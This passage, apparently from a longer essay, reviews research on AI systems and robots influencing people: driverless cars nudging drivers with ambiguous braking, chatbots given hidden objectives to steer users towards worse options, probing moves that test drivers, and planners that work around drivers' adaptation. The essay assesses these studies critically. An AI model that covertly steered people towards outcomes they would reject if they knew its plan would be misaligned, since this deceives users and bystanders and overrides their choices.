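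The requirement that $T$ would have acted differently is a disclosure test applied to one fact. The full disclosure test covers the whole plan and doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. For example, a car run by the obstacle planner drifts towards the next lane with no plan to merge. Drivers who brake because they think it is merging have a false belief, and the car may benefit, but it doesn't intend their braking and so doesn't deceive them. It still fails the disclosure test, because drivers who knew its plan would hold speed. This failure is useful to a designer who wants to fix the car, but it is a poor basis for blaming the car.

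Under the formal definition, an agent can also deceive without knowing the truth. A shopping assistant that tells every customer stocks are low, without checking, would say the same if it observed full shelves. By the behavioural standard, it therefore doesn't believe its own claim, so the claim can count as deception.

This test is harder to apply when everything the agent says is honest. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when they later justified their decisions.

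To call this deception, an assessor would have to find a false belief that the experts acted on, such as that the agent favoured an option because of the evidence. The experiment had no group of experts who were told about the coin, but an assessor could run the disclosure test by adding one. Some of the influence might well survive, because a good argument is still good if a coin decided who would make it.

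### A car that brakes for one second

Most influence on the road is subtler than a faked steering failure. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) tested a driverless car that had the right of way but briefly slowed, as if to help a hesitant driver decide.

Nineteen licensed drivers aged 22 to 28 used a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each waited behind a truck to turn left. When the truck moved off, it revealed an oncoming driverless car 80 metres away, which at its starting speed would arrive in either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds. The driver could turn in front of it or wait. After a quarter of a second, the car either kept its speed or carried out one of four manoeuvres. Each driver met each of the ten combinations of arrival time and car behaviour 20 times, for a total of 3,800 decisions.

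The researchers fitted a logistic regression, in which each coefficient is a change in the natural logarithm of the odds. The table converts these coefficients into multipliers of the odds. The first row gives the effect of one more second of gap at the start, and the other rows are relative to a car at constant speed.

| What changed | Coefficient for turning | Odds of turning | Odds of a negative rating |
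|---|---|---|---|
| One more second of gap | 1.82 | × 6.2 | × 1.7 |
| Brakes for 1 second, then regains its speed | 0.50 | × 1.65 | × 2.1 |
| Brakes for 2 seconds and stays slow | 1.50 | × 4.5 | × 31 |
| Accelerates for 1 second, then slows again | -0.13 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Accelerates for 2 seconds and stays fast | -0.78 | × 0.46 | no clear effect |

If the car braked briefly, a driver who would otherwise turn half the time would turn about 62% of the time. Braking left the car only four metres behind where it would have been, so it arrived 0.22 to 0.28 seconds later, depending on its starting speed.

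Even a short delay can have a large effect because drivers are very sensitive to small differences in the gap. An extra second has an effect of 1.82, so a real delay of 0.22 to 0.28 seconds would by itself produce a coefficient of 0.41 to 0.50. The measured coefficient was 0.50. On average, drivers therefore responded about as much as they would have if they had known exactly when the car would arrive. If that is right, the braking passes the disclosure test. But the estimate is rough. The standard error is 0.14, so the true effect could be 50% smaller or larger than measured, and the effect of an extra second comes from comparing only two starting gaps.

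What the driver sees halfway through the manoeuvre suggests that the influence does rely on a false belief. When the car stops braking, it would take 4.3 seconds to arrive at its current speed, but it is about to accelerate and will arrive in 3.5. At the lower speed, the times are 6.1 and 4.5 seconds. A driver who commits at that moment therefore has less time than it seems. Up to then, the manoeuvre is also identical to the long deceleration, in which the car does give up its priority.

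The researchers' best-fitting model of the decision makes this worry more serious. In it, drivers gather noisy evidence about the car's current distance and time to arrival until they have enough to decide, starting with a bias towards going. Adding a separate term for acceleration didn't improve the fit, so drivers seem to have responded to how far off the car looked, which the braking distorted, and not to the braking as a message.

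The braking is an honest signal if the driver takes it to mean that there is slightly more time, but not if the driver takes it to mean that the car is giving way. Zgonnikov and colleagues call their manoeuvres "ambiguous by design", since the car briefly signals that it will yield and then asserts its priority. They don't recommend using them yet. A follow-up study could settle this by explaining the manoeuvre to half the drivers beforehand and checking whether they still turn more often. A designer could remove the ambiguity by making the car stay slow once the other driver starts to turn, so that a driver who expects it to yield is right.

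The negative ratings are a poor measure of whether the car's behaviour was honest. Drivers gave them by pressing a button whenever the car's behaviour seemed confusing, weird or unintuitive. They pressed it most for the long deceleration, which gave them several extra seconds, and much less for the brief brake. Most of the negative ratings came from drivers who waited. A driver who went early had little chance to notice the car speeding up again, and might never learn that the gap was smaller than it looked.

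### Advisers with a hidden objective

People can easily misjudge an adviser's purpose. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested this with chatbots that had a hidden reason to recommend a bad option. The experiment appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, after a 2025 preprint, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*.

The 233 participants faced hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three advisers. One tried to benefit the user, one had a hidden objective, and one had the same kind of objective and a set of established psychological tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*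 (2026), the prompt gave the adviser 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and nothing for the best.

The table's odds of rating the hidden option above the best one are relative to the neutral adviser and come from the preprint's abstract. The helpfulness figures come from the published version, as reported by Nonalgorithmic.

| Adviser | Financial: odds | Financial: called it helpful | Emotional: odds | Emotional: called it helpful |
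|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 97.5% | 1 | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | × 5.24 | 86.8% | × 5.52 | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | × 7.96 | 78.9% | × 5.71 | 75.6% |

The largest shift in preferences towards the worse options was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional ones. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) overstates the effect because it reports the increase in odds as people choosing bad options five to eight times more often. If 10% of people preferred the bad option with a neutral adviser, multiplying the odds by 5.24 would raise that to about 37%, which is less than four times as many.

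An adviser that had the wrong goal but no added psychological tactics did most of the damage, and adding the tactics did not clearly increase it overall. An assessor who searches transcripts for known tactics could therefore miss the problem. In the emotional scenarios, participants were about as likely to call that adviser helpful as the neutral one, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that an adviser is acting in their interest.

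The experiment is still limited evidence about false beliefs. The decisions had no real consequences, the advisers had participants' personality profiles, and some participants noticed possible ulterior motives without being asked. No group knew about the scoring rule, so the experiment didn't test whether people who knew the adviser earned 100 points for misleading them would ignore its recommendation. Experiments that disclosed an AI's interests give reason to doubt that they would, even though it seems obvious.

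### Signals that nobody notices

A different objection is that much innocent coordination works without anyone noticing it. Two people carrying a sofa feel which way the other is leaning and adjust, and neither could say afterwards what the signal was. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) describes a robot that communicates through motion on purpose. As it and a person carry an object past an obstacle, the robot keeps estimating how unsure its partner is about which side they will take. Its controller penalizes that uncertainty, so the robot sometimes moves the object to make the route clearer. In a study with 24 people, teams performed better with this robot than with versions that lacked the communicative part, and people judged it a more fluent and competent partner.

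The objection counts against the hidden-influence account, under which an assessor asks whether the person noticed the influence, but not against the disclosure test. A partner who knew that the robot leaned left to signal that it meant to pass on the left would follow it just as readily. The assessor should suppose that the partner learned of this habit beforehand, because a running commentary during the carry might make anyone clumsy for reasons unrelated to deception.

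Some harmless influence fails the test. A surprise party works only if the guest of honour expects a quiet evening, and a conjuring trick works only if the audience looks at the wrong hand. The audience, unlike the guest, has agreed to be fooled. A failed test shows that an influence relies on a false belief, but the assessor still has to ask whether the person would mind.

### People who know and follow anyway

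The more serious objection is that disclosure may change very little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. That share was 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and 55.5% when participants were also warned and saw "Sponsored" labels.

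Persuasion added 34.4 percentage points without disclosure and 28.7 with it, so about five-sixths of the effect remained. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a drop of about 12 points. In another group, the model was told to hide its persuasion, and the share fell to 40.7%. The chatbot was less effective when it hid its aim, perhaps because it had to push less hard, so its effect can't have come mainly from concealment.

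But showing people a label doesn't ensure that they know what it discloses. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which products the system had favoured, and scored each answer by the share of the named products that were sponsored. Even with the labels on screen, the average was only 35.1%. Participants could also keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and got the same choice again after learning how the experiment worked. The share who kept the book fell by about five points in the labelled group, as it did in the two groups that used a persuasive chatbot without labels. If participants had already learned everything that mattered to them from the labels, the explanation should have changed their choices much less.

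Disclosure was also incomplete in an experiment on investing. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Someone investing 50 units per period would have about 43.7 left after fees in one fund and 42.7 in the other, and the same market growth then applied to both. Which fund paid more therefore depended on the amount invested, not on how the market performed.

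Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. When a chatbot promoted the worse one, only 34.4% did. In another version, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice. This disclosure made almost no difference, as 35.2% chose the better fund. However, investors didn't know which fund earned the bonus, so they knew that the adviser had an interest but not what its plan was. They could reasonably hope that what was good for the bank was good for them too. With human advisers who had a similarly disclosed interest, a higher share of investors, 48.8%, chose the better fund.

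For both experiments, a proper disclosure test would name the promoted product, explain that the system had instructions to recommend it regardless of its merits, and check that people understood this before they chose. It would also include a group that nobody tried to influence, because without one the assessor can't tell how much influence disclosure could have removed.

An AI tool may still influence people who know it is biased. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with help from a biased autocomplete tool. Their stated attitudes moved towards the tool's position, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. The suggestions had more influence as autocomplete than as static text, which suggests that people partly persuaded themselves by writing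 the biased views into their own work. This kind of influence may depend very little on what people believe about the tool, in which case correcting a false belief would leave most of it in place.

This shows that the test question, "Would it still work?", is ambiguous. It can mean whether the person would respond the same way, or whether they would still have good reason to, given their own aims. In the merge example, both readings give the same answer because, in the model, a driver who knows something acts on it. With the chatbots, they can give different answers. An investor who knows everything about the chatbot may still follow it into the worse fund, but has no financial reason to. A reader who knows everything about the sponsored books may still want one, because the researchers chose them at random and some were probably good.

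An assessor should therefore require an influence to pass the test on both readings. If only the actual response counted, a company could clear a harmful influence by showing that people can't resist it even when warned. Herweg makes a similar point about regulation in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), arguing that transparency isn't enough and that what matters is the objective built into the system and the economic interests behind it.

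People who correct for an adviser's bias can still be worse off because of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI that tilts its answers towards what each user would like to believe. Sophisticated users expect the tilt and filter out its predictable part, but they learn less than they could have, because the AI has also made its answers depend less on the facts, and users can't recover the missing information by discounting the tilt.

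## Deciding what counts as consent

Consent can make an influence acceptable even when it relies on a false belief, as it does for a magician's audience. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) cite the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner's observation that consent turns a brawl into a boxing match. But consent has limits, since a boxer who agrees to be punched hasn't agreed to be punched by someone with a horseshoe in their glove.

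Consent also means little if the person couldn't have refused. In the merge example, the driver refuses by holding speed. They lose two seconds by doing so if the car signals, fifty if it cuts in, and none if it fakes a steering failure, but in the last case they don't know that. An assessor therefore has to check both what the person would lose by refusing and whether the person knows it. Judged by lost time alone, the faked failure would leave the driver freest to refuse.

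### What people have and haven't agreed to

Consent is clearest when it is explicit, as when a user asks a fitness app to nag them whenever they skip a run. But systems often do more than people agreed to. Andriella and colleagues note that participants in robot studies usually agree to audio, video and interaction logs without knowing what the robot will infer from them, partly because researchers don't tell them, to avoid changing how they behave. Commercial products have the same problem, but no ethics board oversees them. Withdrawing consent also takes more than switching the robot off, because the profile it has built remains until somebody deletes it.

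Standing consent comes from shared rules. Anyone who drives accepts, without being asked each time, that other drivers will indicate and merge, but this consent doesn't cover bluffing.

People can also consent to a goal without consenting to the means. Someone who asks an assistant to help them save money has agreed to reminders, but not to invented stories about bankrupt neighbours. The partner in Hong and colleagues' cooking game may have wanted a high score without agreeing to let the agent block the onions.

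Bystanders never chose to deal with the system. A household robot set up for one person may also collect data about relatives and visitors. Andriella and colleagues argue that a robot makes this worse than a fixed camera does because it moves around, so visitors can't easily tell what it can sense. It can also approach them and draw information out of them. The other driver in the merge example is a bystander to the car's maker, but road rules cover much of what happens between the driver and the car. A dinner guest has no comparable rules for dealing with the host's robot.

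The law gives bystanders some protection. Berzuk and colleagues cite *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case of a woman who found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The court held that the manufacturer owed its consumers reasonable care even though they had no contract with it. A designer can likewise accept a duty of reasonable care to bystanders without assuming that they have agreed to anything.

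| Basis | What would show it | How the person withdraws | What a refusal looks like to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | A record that the person understood this particular influence and agreed to it | Tells the system to stop and has the operator delete what it learned | A command, or an attempt to leave |
| Standing consent | A written rule or settled custom that covers the move | Refuses the individual request; escaping the rule itself means leaving the road | A driver who holds speed or closes the gap |
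| Consent to the goal only | Agreement to the aim, with no agreement to the method | Rejects the method and keeps the goal | Poor progress towards the goal |
| None (bystander) | Nothing, unless a shared rule covers the move | Walks away, or asks the owner to switch the system off | Silence, missing data, a person out of view |

Systems are most likely to go wrong in the last column. An agent scored on savings treats a user who dismisses the savings reminders as one who needs more of them. A car that replans ten times a second can repeat a request a tenth of a second after someone refuses it. Unless the designer makes the software store refusals and act on them, they are only obstacles to plan around. The planner will also tend to favour moves that people can't refuse, as the noisy driver model showed.

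### Informed consent and social robots

Medicine and research use a stricter standard, *informed consent*, which requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. Berzuk and colleagues argue that users of social robots, which communicate through human- or animal-like behaviour, can rarely give it.

Their first reason is that a robot's appearance misleads people about what it can do. A robot can close its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. A robot that follows someone's gaze seems to be paying attention when it is only tracking a face. Contract law offers little help because it presumes that people who meet face to face are in a good position to judge who they are dealing with.

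The second reason is that understanding a robot may not be enough to resist it. People get attached to film characters they know don't exist. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues describe, participants doing a menial task knew they could quit at any time, but a robot pressed them to continue whenever they tried. Nearly half obeyed, and some explained that they didn't think the robot could respond to anything unexpected.

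Berzuk and colleagues discuss a robot for autistic children. Parents may have to accept the company's terms as they stand or go without the robot, so their choice may not be very free. Even if the parents understand the system, the child may not.

One reply is that a robot's inner life doesn't matter. The philosopher John Danaher argues for judging robots by their outward behaviour, and others point out that we don't require nurses to feel the kindness they show. Danaher still objects strongly to robots that conceal abilities, such as the hidden camera, but is less worried about robots that pretend to have abilities they lack. Berzuk and colleagues answer that pretended abilities can also do harm by leading people to trust a robot too much. They're right, but Danaher's distinction still helps a designer decide what to disclose first, because a user deciding whether to undress in front of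 a robot needs to know about its camera more than about its feigned emotions.

The argument may also be too broad. Patients misunderstand their treatment too, and someone who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that they will lose an entire organ. That is a reason for doctors to explain better, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody can consent to surgery. The obedience experiment doesn't show that robots are a special case, since a human supervisor might have kept as many people working. Berzuk and colleagues concede that researchers often stage such demonstrations to exaggerate the effect.

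They still think consent is worth pursuing. They want robots' appearance to match their abilities more closely, and any remaining mismatch to involve only things that matter little to the user's decision. They also want designers to take particular care not to influence the decision whether to deal with the robot at all. Where consent remains weak, legal duties can help protect users. A bar has to take steps to keep its customers safe even though they chose to drink, because it profits from their drinking and alcohol weakens their judgement. A company that profits from a charming robot could have similar duties.

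### Moves made to learn about a person

Probing actions are hard to judge by any of these standards because they can be brief, nearly harmless and useful to everyone, yet the person being probed usually doesn't know they are happening.

Sadigh and colleagues introduced the method for driving in 2016. The car keeps a belief $b$, a set of probabilities over things it can't see, such as whether the other driver is attentive. It updates $b$ after each of the driver's actions, giving more weight to the possibilities that made the action likely. Its uncertainty is the *entropy* of that belief, $H(b) = -\sum b \log b$, which is highest when every possibility is equally likely and zero when the car is certain. The car's reward is the drop in uncertainty plus its ordinary task reward:

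$$r_R = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \mu\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

The weight $\mu$ sets how much the task counts relative to the information. The car plans before the driver responds, so it averages over the responses its human model predicts.

Suppose the merging car assigns equal probability to the other driver being considerate or stubborn, which is one bit of uncertainty using base-2 logarithms. If the car waits, both kinds of driver hold speed, so the uncertainty stays the same. If it nudges towards the lane and back, a considerate driver eases off nine times in ten and a stubborn one only once in ten. Whatever the driver does, the car then assigns 90% probability to one kind, and its uncertainty drops by about 0.53 bits. Suppose the nudge also delays the car by half a second. The score counts this delay but not any time the driver loses. If $\mu$ is 1, nudging scores 0.03 and waiting scores 0,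 so the car nudges. If $\mu$ is 2, it waits.

The bonus for information is a shortcut. An ideal planner would value information only as far as it improved later decisions, but that planning problem is too hard to solve exactly. With the shortcut, a car can earn reward for testing a driver even if it has no use for what it learns.

Sadigh and colleagues tried this with eight people in a driving simulator, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them, or inched into a junction. It identified their state significantly more accurately than a car that only watched. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* later reported that probing also made the car drive more efficiently.

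The car backed off when it estimated that a driver was distracted, but it had to test the driver to find out, and a distracted driver is the most likely to hit a car that brakes for no apparent reason. It also had no category for refusal. Sadigh and colleagues interpret an aggressive driver speeding up to keep the car out as a sign that the driver is attentive. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether people accept being probed, and that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive.

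Later work makes the problem of consent more explicit. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) object that a car that only watches learns just what "the human chooses to exhibit". The driver in their simulation isn't hiding a preference, though the word "chooses" might suggest it. The driver wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is following an autonomous car that starts at 20. A car that only watched estimated the desired speed at 19.86, roughly its own speed, while a car that probed estimated it at 23.56. If the driver seems to want to go faster than a cutoff such as 23 metres per second, the probing car then brakes to block them until they change lanes. A driver who might not mind having their preferred speed measured could well object to being blocked because of it.

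*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the method to several people at once, and *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) extends it to lane changes in which each driver's movements inform the other. These extensions make consent harder to get because one person's agreement can't cover a whole group.

### A cook and a hider

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (September 2026), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues applied the same technique to a partner and to an opponent. Their robot looks for *critical decision points*, situations in which the person's next action would depend on their goal. It finds them by comparing the next actions for each pair of possible goals and adding up the disagreements. It then plans several moves ahead, weighing progress on the task against the chance to see the person at such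 a point.

In the cooking task, the robot and a person work in turns to make one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. If salad and stew are both possible, the robot fetches the rest of the ingredients they share. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the recipe.

A recipe took 18.7 steps on average when nobody made a mistake. In simulation, Ghose and colleagues' new method added 0.70 steps. An adapted version of Sadigh and colleagues' information-gathering planner added 7.02, a version of the new method that ignored earlier actions added 9.46, and a method that inferred the goal without steering the cook added 11.0. The adapted planner did badly because it made overly specific moves, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie. The new method did better by choosing steps that would be useful for many recipes.

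In the competitive task, a robot plays hide-and-seek against a hider that follows one of six to eight possible strategies. The seeker shows itself so that the hider runs, then hides and watches. The hider resumes its original route as if the danger had passed, at a point where the possible routes diverge, and the seeker learns where to intercept it. This seeker caught the hider faster than two rival methods in all four simulated settings. With physical robots, over five trials for each of six strategies, it needed about 27 time steps. A seeker that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that only chased the hider took 24 more.

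These results show that the technique works on people who behave as the robot expects. The humans in the simulations followed scripts, and one of the researchers played the human in the physical tests. The method assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their goal. Nobody in the study could be surprised or annoyed at being steered, so the study provides no evidence about whether people would consent to it.

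### Does consent explain the difference, or the objective?

Most people would probably welcome the cooking robot and feel uneasy about a machine that frightens them into revealing where they are going, perhaps because the first uses what it learns to help and the second uses it to win. Yet it's hard to see what is wrong with the second machine's trick in hide-and-seek, since someone who agrees to play expects the seeker to try tricks. The trick still fails the disclosure test, because the hider would change route if they knew the plan.

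To separate the two explanations, we can keep the technique and the helpful objective but remove the consent. Suppose a care robot makes tea with an elderly resident and always leaves the last few steps to them, to find out whether their memory is failing. It uses the same method as the cooking robot, and it uses what it learns to give better care. Many residents would still object, because they agreed to help with the tea and not to a memory test. Now suppose a sales robot starts to lead a customer towards the door to see how much they hesitate, and sets its price accordingly. It competes with the customer much as the seeker does with the hider, but without the customer's consent.

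Consent therefore explains these cases better than the objective does. The objective still matters when nobody has asked for consent, because it affects whether the agent can reasonably presume it. A cook who wants help benefits from the robot knowing the recipe. But the robot can't treat a customer's silence as agreement to let it learn the most they would pay, because the customer has good reason to keep that private.

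One way to check a probe is to phrase it as a question and consider whether the person would willingly answer it. They would readily answer "What are you making?", but they may not want to answer "Is your memory getting worse?" and almost certainly wouldn't want to answer "What's the most you would pay?" Their consent also covers only the use they had in mind. Someone who lets a robot see that they are making a kale smoothie hasn't agreed to let the robot's manufacturer sell that fact to a supermarket.

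In traffic, a consent standard favours nudging over braking. Drivers generally accept that a car may edge towards their lane to signal that it needs room, but they haven't accepted that a car may brake in front of them to test whether they are awake, even if it would use the result to keep them safe.

### What a designer can do

The most direct option is to ask first. Ghose and colleagues argue that questions are a burden, that some people can't easily answer them aloud, and that an answer such as "oatmeal" leaves open whether to use milk or water. These objections are fair in real kitchens but weaker in the experiment, where the recipe's name would have been enough for the robot. If a question took as long as one cooking step, asking would add 1 step, compared with 0.70 for steering. Saving 0.30 of a step seems a poor reason not to ask. Asking has more drawbacks when people have a motive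 to lie, and it's impossible when the person is in another car.

Alternatively, the agent can announce what it is doing. Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots disclose what they infer and give cues when they are recording or using stored data, since people forget what they agreed to at the start. An announcement can spoil the measurement, because a driver who learns that a car is testing their attention will start to pay attention. Announcing the test also doesn't amount to getting consent, since the person may have no way to refuse.

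An opt-out lets people refuse. Andriella and colleagues suggest letting users adjust how much a robot senses and adapts in each context, so that refusing one thing doesn't mean giving up the whole product. When people refuse, the designer gets less data and the robot is less helpful to them. Bystanders are the difficult case because they may not know there is anything to opt out of. The robot may also have to recognise a visitor's face to remember their refusal, and that could be more intrusive than the original probe.

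Finally, the designer can restrict the agent to moves that shared rules already allow. In the merge example, the car may then wait or signal, so it gains four seconds instead of the seven it would gain by the pretence. It can still learn how considerate other drivers are from their responses to an honest signal, but only when it has a reason to signal. For strangers on the road this is usually the best choice, since the car can't ask them and they can't opt out.

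Someone still has to write down what the rules allow, and driving customs differ between cities. Those customs also developed among human drivers, who test each other's reactions only occasionally. A fleet of self-driving cars could test every driver in a city several times a day, which is more than anyone accepted by getting a driving licence. A designer who relies on custom should therefore also limit how often the fleet tests drivers, even though this will make some merges slower.

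## Checking whether the effect can be undone

A fleet of driverless cars that meets the same drivers every day can influence them at three levels. It can change a driver's next action, such as braking to leave a gap. It can change the driver's latent strategy, such as a habit of yielding to driverless cars. At the deepest level, it can change what the driver wants, so that someone who used to mind being held up no longer does.

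The deeper the change, the harder it is for the person to object. A driver who has given up a gap has the same habits and values a minute later, and can complain to the operator or hold speed next time. A driver who has grown timid over a hundred merges may still resent the cars, but now yields before thinking about it. Someone whose values have changed may have no complaint at all, because the change replaced the values they would have used to judge it. If asked, they will probably tell an assessor that they are satisfied, whether they were educated or indoctrinated.

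### A car that lost its hold on drivers

Sagheb and colleagues tested whether a planner's influence on drivers lasts. Their car used the leader-follower method from Sadigh's work, with an objective that rewarded keeping the human driver slow and penalised collisions. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and not crashing, so they scored lower when the car slowed them down.

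Forty-five people took part online and ten in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the car 36 times, with 12 encounters each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Online participants watched the start of an encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. In the simulator, the researchers measured how far the driver got. The table compares each person's first and last encounters.

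| Setting | Online: change in choosing to pass | In person: change in distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | More passing (Z = -4.583, p < 0.001) | Further (t(9) = -2.4, p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | More passing (Z = -3.838, p < 0.001) | Further (t(9) = -3.1, p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | No significant change (Z = -1.155, p = 0.248) | Further (t(9) = -5.6, p < 0.001) |
| All three | More passing (Z = -5.798, p < 0.001) | Further (t(29) = -5.952, p < 0.001) |

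The car slowed people at first, but the effect faded as they learned to ignore or avoid it. Online participants rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the effect there could not fade much.

The in-person drivers had practised on each road without the car until they scored like experts, so they probably weren't just getting better at driving. But nobody drove beside a car that wasn't set up to slow them, so some of the change may have come from drivers growing bolder as they learned that a crash only lowered their score. Participants could also see their score, which gave them quick feedback that commuters don't get, so real drivers may adapt more slowly.

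### Planning around the driver's adaptation

The leader-follower planner failed because it assumed that people would always respond to the same move in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues replace its human model with one that has three parts:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$
$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$
$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The driver's latent strategy $z$, such as driving defensively, determines their next action. The short-term dynamics $g_s$ describe how the strategy changes in response to the car, following rules $\phi$ such as "slow down if the car merges in front". The long-term dynamics $g_l$ describe how those rules change, for instance when a driver loses patience and starts accelerating to block the car. Earlier methods left out the long-term dynamics. The car can't observe $z$ or $\phi$, so it keeps a belief about both, as a probing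 car does, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward over all future encounters.

One of the researchers' simulated drivers normally responds to the car, but once the car has merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters, it takes the initiative and expects the car to respond. After a crash, it goes back to responding. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed this driver more than the leader-follower planner did, and crashed less often.

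A similar rule shows what such planning could do in the merge example. Suppose the designers have removed the pretence, and the driver tolerates three cut-ins in any six meetings but stops yielding after a fourth. A planner that models the driver's behaviour as fixed keeps cutting in until the driver holds speed and both lose 50 seconds. A planner that models the rule cuts in three times out of six and signals the other three times. Over the six meetings, the car gains 30 seconds and the driver loses 15. If the car signalled every time, it would gain 24 and the driver would lose 6. Cutting in three times therefore gains the car six more seconds and loses the driver nine more, but never annoys the driver enough to stop yielding.

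#### A drone that keeps people guessing

Sagheb and colleagues also tested how people respond to robots that plan for adaptation. In the first study, 11 people carried blocks across a room to build a tower while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone used a simplified version of the new method, with a bonus for making the person more uncertain about its objective. A probing car's bonus uses the same entropy measure but rewards the car for reducing its own uncertainty. The drone sometimes backed off when the person was still far away and sometimes only when they were close.

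Over 25 crossings with each version, this drone spent significantly less time backing up than a leader-follower drone, t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001. The leader-follower drone backed up more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The study is therefore stronger evidence that unpredictability increases a robot's influence than that it makes the influence last.

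The drone would probably fail the disclosure test. A person who knew that it always backed off in time could keep walking, and the bonus rewards the drone for hiding this from them.

The fading influence and the drone study both first appeared in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), so an assessor shouldn't count that paper and the later one as independent evidence.

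In the second study, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the car. They encountered each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version used the leader-follower planner, one added random noise to that planner, and one used the full long-term model. The long-term planner held drivers back more than either of the others on both roads (p < 0.001). Drivers also found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. Adding random noise didn't have the same effect, so erratic driving alone isn't enough to produce it.

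Sagheb and colleagues report that only the long-term planner was still influencing drivers at the end. Their example trajectories support this, but the significance tests they report compare the planners' overall results, not early encounters with late ones. Both studies measured influence only while the robot was present. They didn't test how participants drove afterwards around an ordinary car, so the results don't show whether the drivers themselves had changed or were still reacting to a car that kept changing how it slowed them.

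#### Is adaptation a safeguard or a fault?

Sagheb and colleagues treat the fading influence as a problem to solve, with some justification. A driver who learns to block merging cars may become more aggressive towards everyone, and a car that can't predict this will keep making it worse. In their simulations, the planner that didn't account for adaptation also crashed more.

But adaptation is also how people protect themselves from being pushed around. When they notice that yielding to the car delays them, they stop yielding, and they don't need to identify its objective or file a complaint to do so. The participants in these studies had good reason to stop, since the car gained only by slowing them down. A planner that anticipates and works around this resistance removes a safeguard that operates even when designers and regulators have overlooked a problem.

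A designer can use the long-term model $g_l$ to forecast that frequent merging will make drivers hostile or timid, and then make the car merge less. But the planner can also use the model to estimate how much people will tolerate. An assessor can tell these uses apart by checking what the car does after a driver stops yielding. A car designed to respect this refusal waits or signals next time instead of searching for a move the driver hasn't yet learned to resist.

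### When the influence changes what a person wants

People face the problem of changing values even when no AI is involved. The Cardiff University blog post *choosing for changing selves i* gives the example of someone deciding whether to become a parent, who expects that having a child would change their values. Should they decide by their current values or by those they would have as a parent?

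Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this question into a form that a planner can work with. A standard decision problem has one fixed reward function. Their *dynamic-reward* version adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states, which cover anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can move the person from one to another:

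$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

If some policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach, there is no difficulty. Otherwise the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide which state's standards count.

#### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original outlook at the next step. Bob's two sets of values score the system's actions like this:

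| Values doing the scoring | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | 10 | -100 |
| Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist | -100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up rewards as Bob experiences them, so that each step counts by the values he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*, and argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement come close to it. Leaving Bob alone for $H$ steps earns $10H$. Influencing him throughout costs 100 once, while he still objects, and then earns 100 a step:

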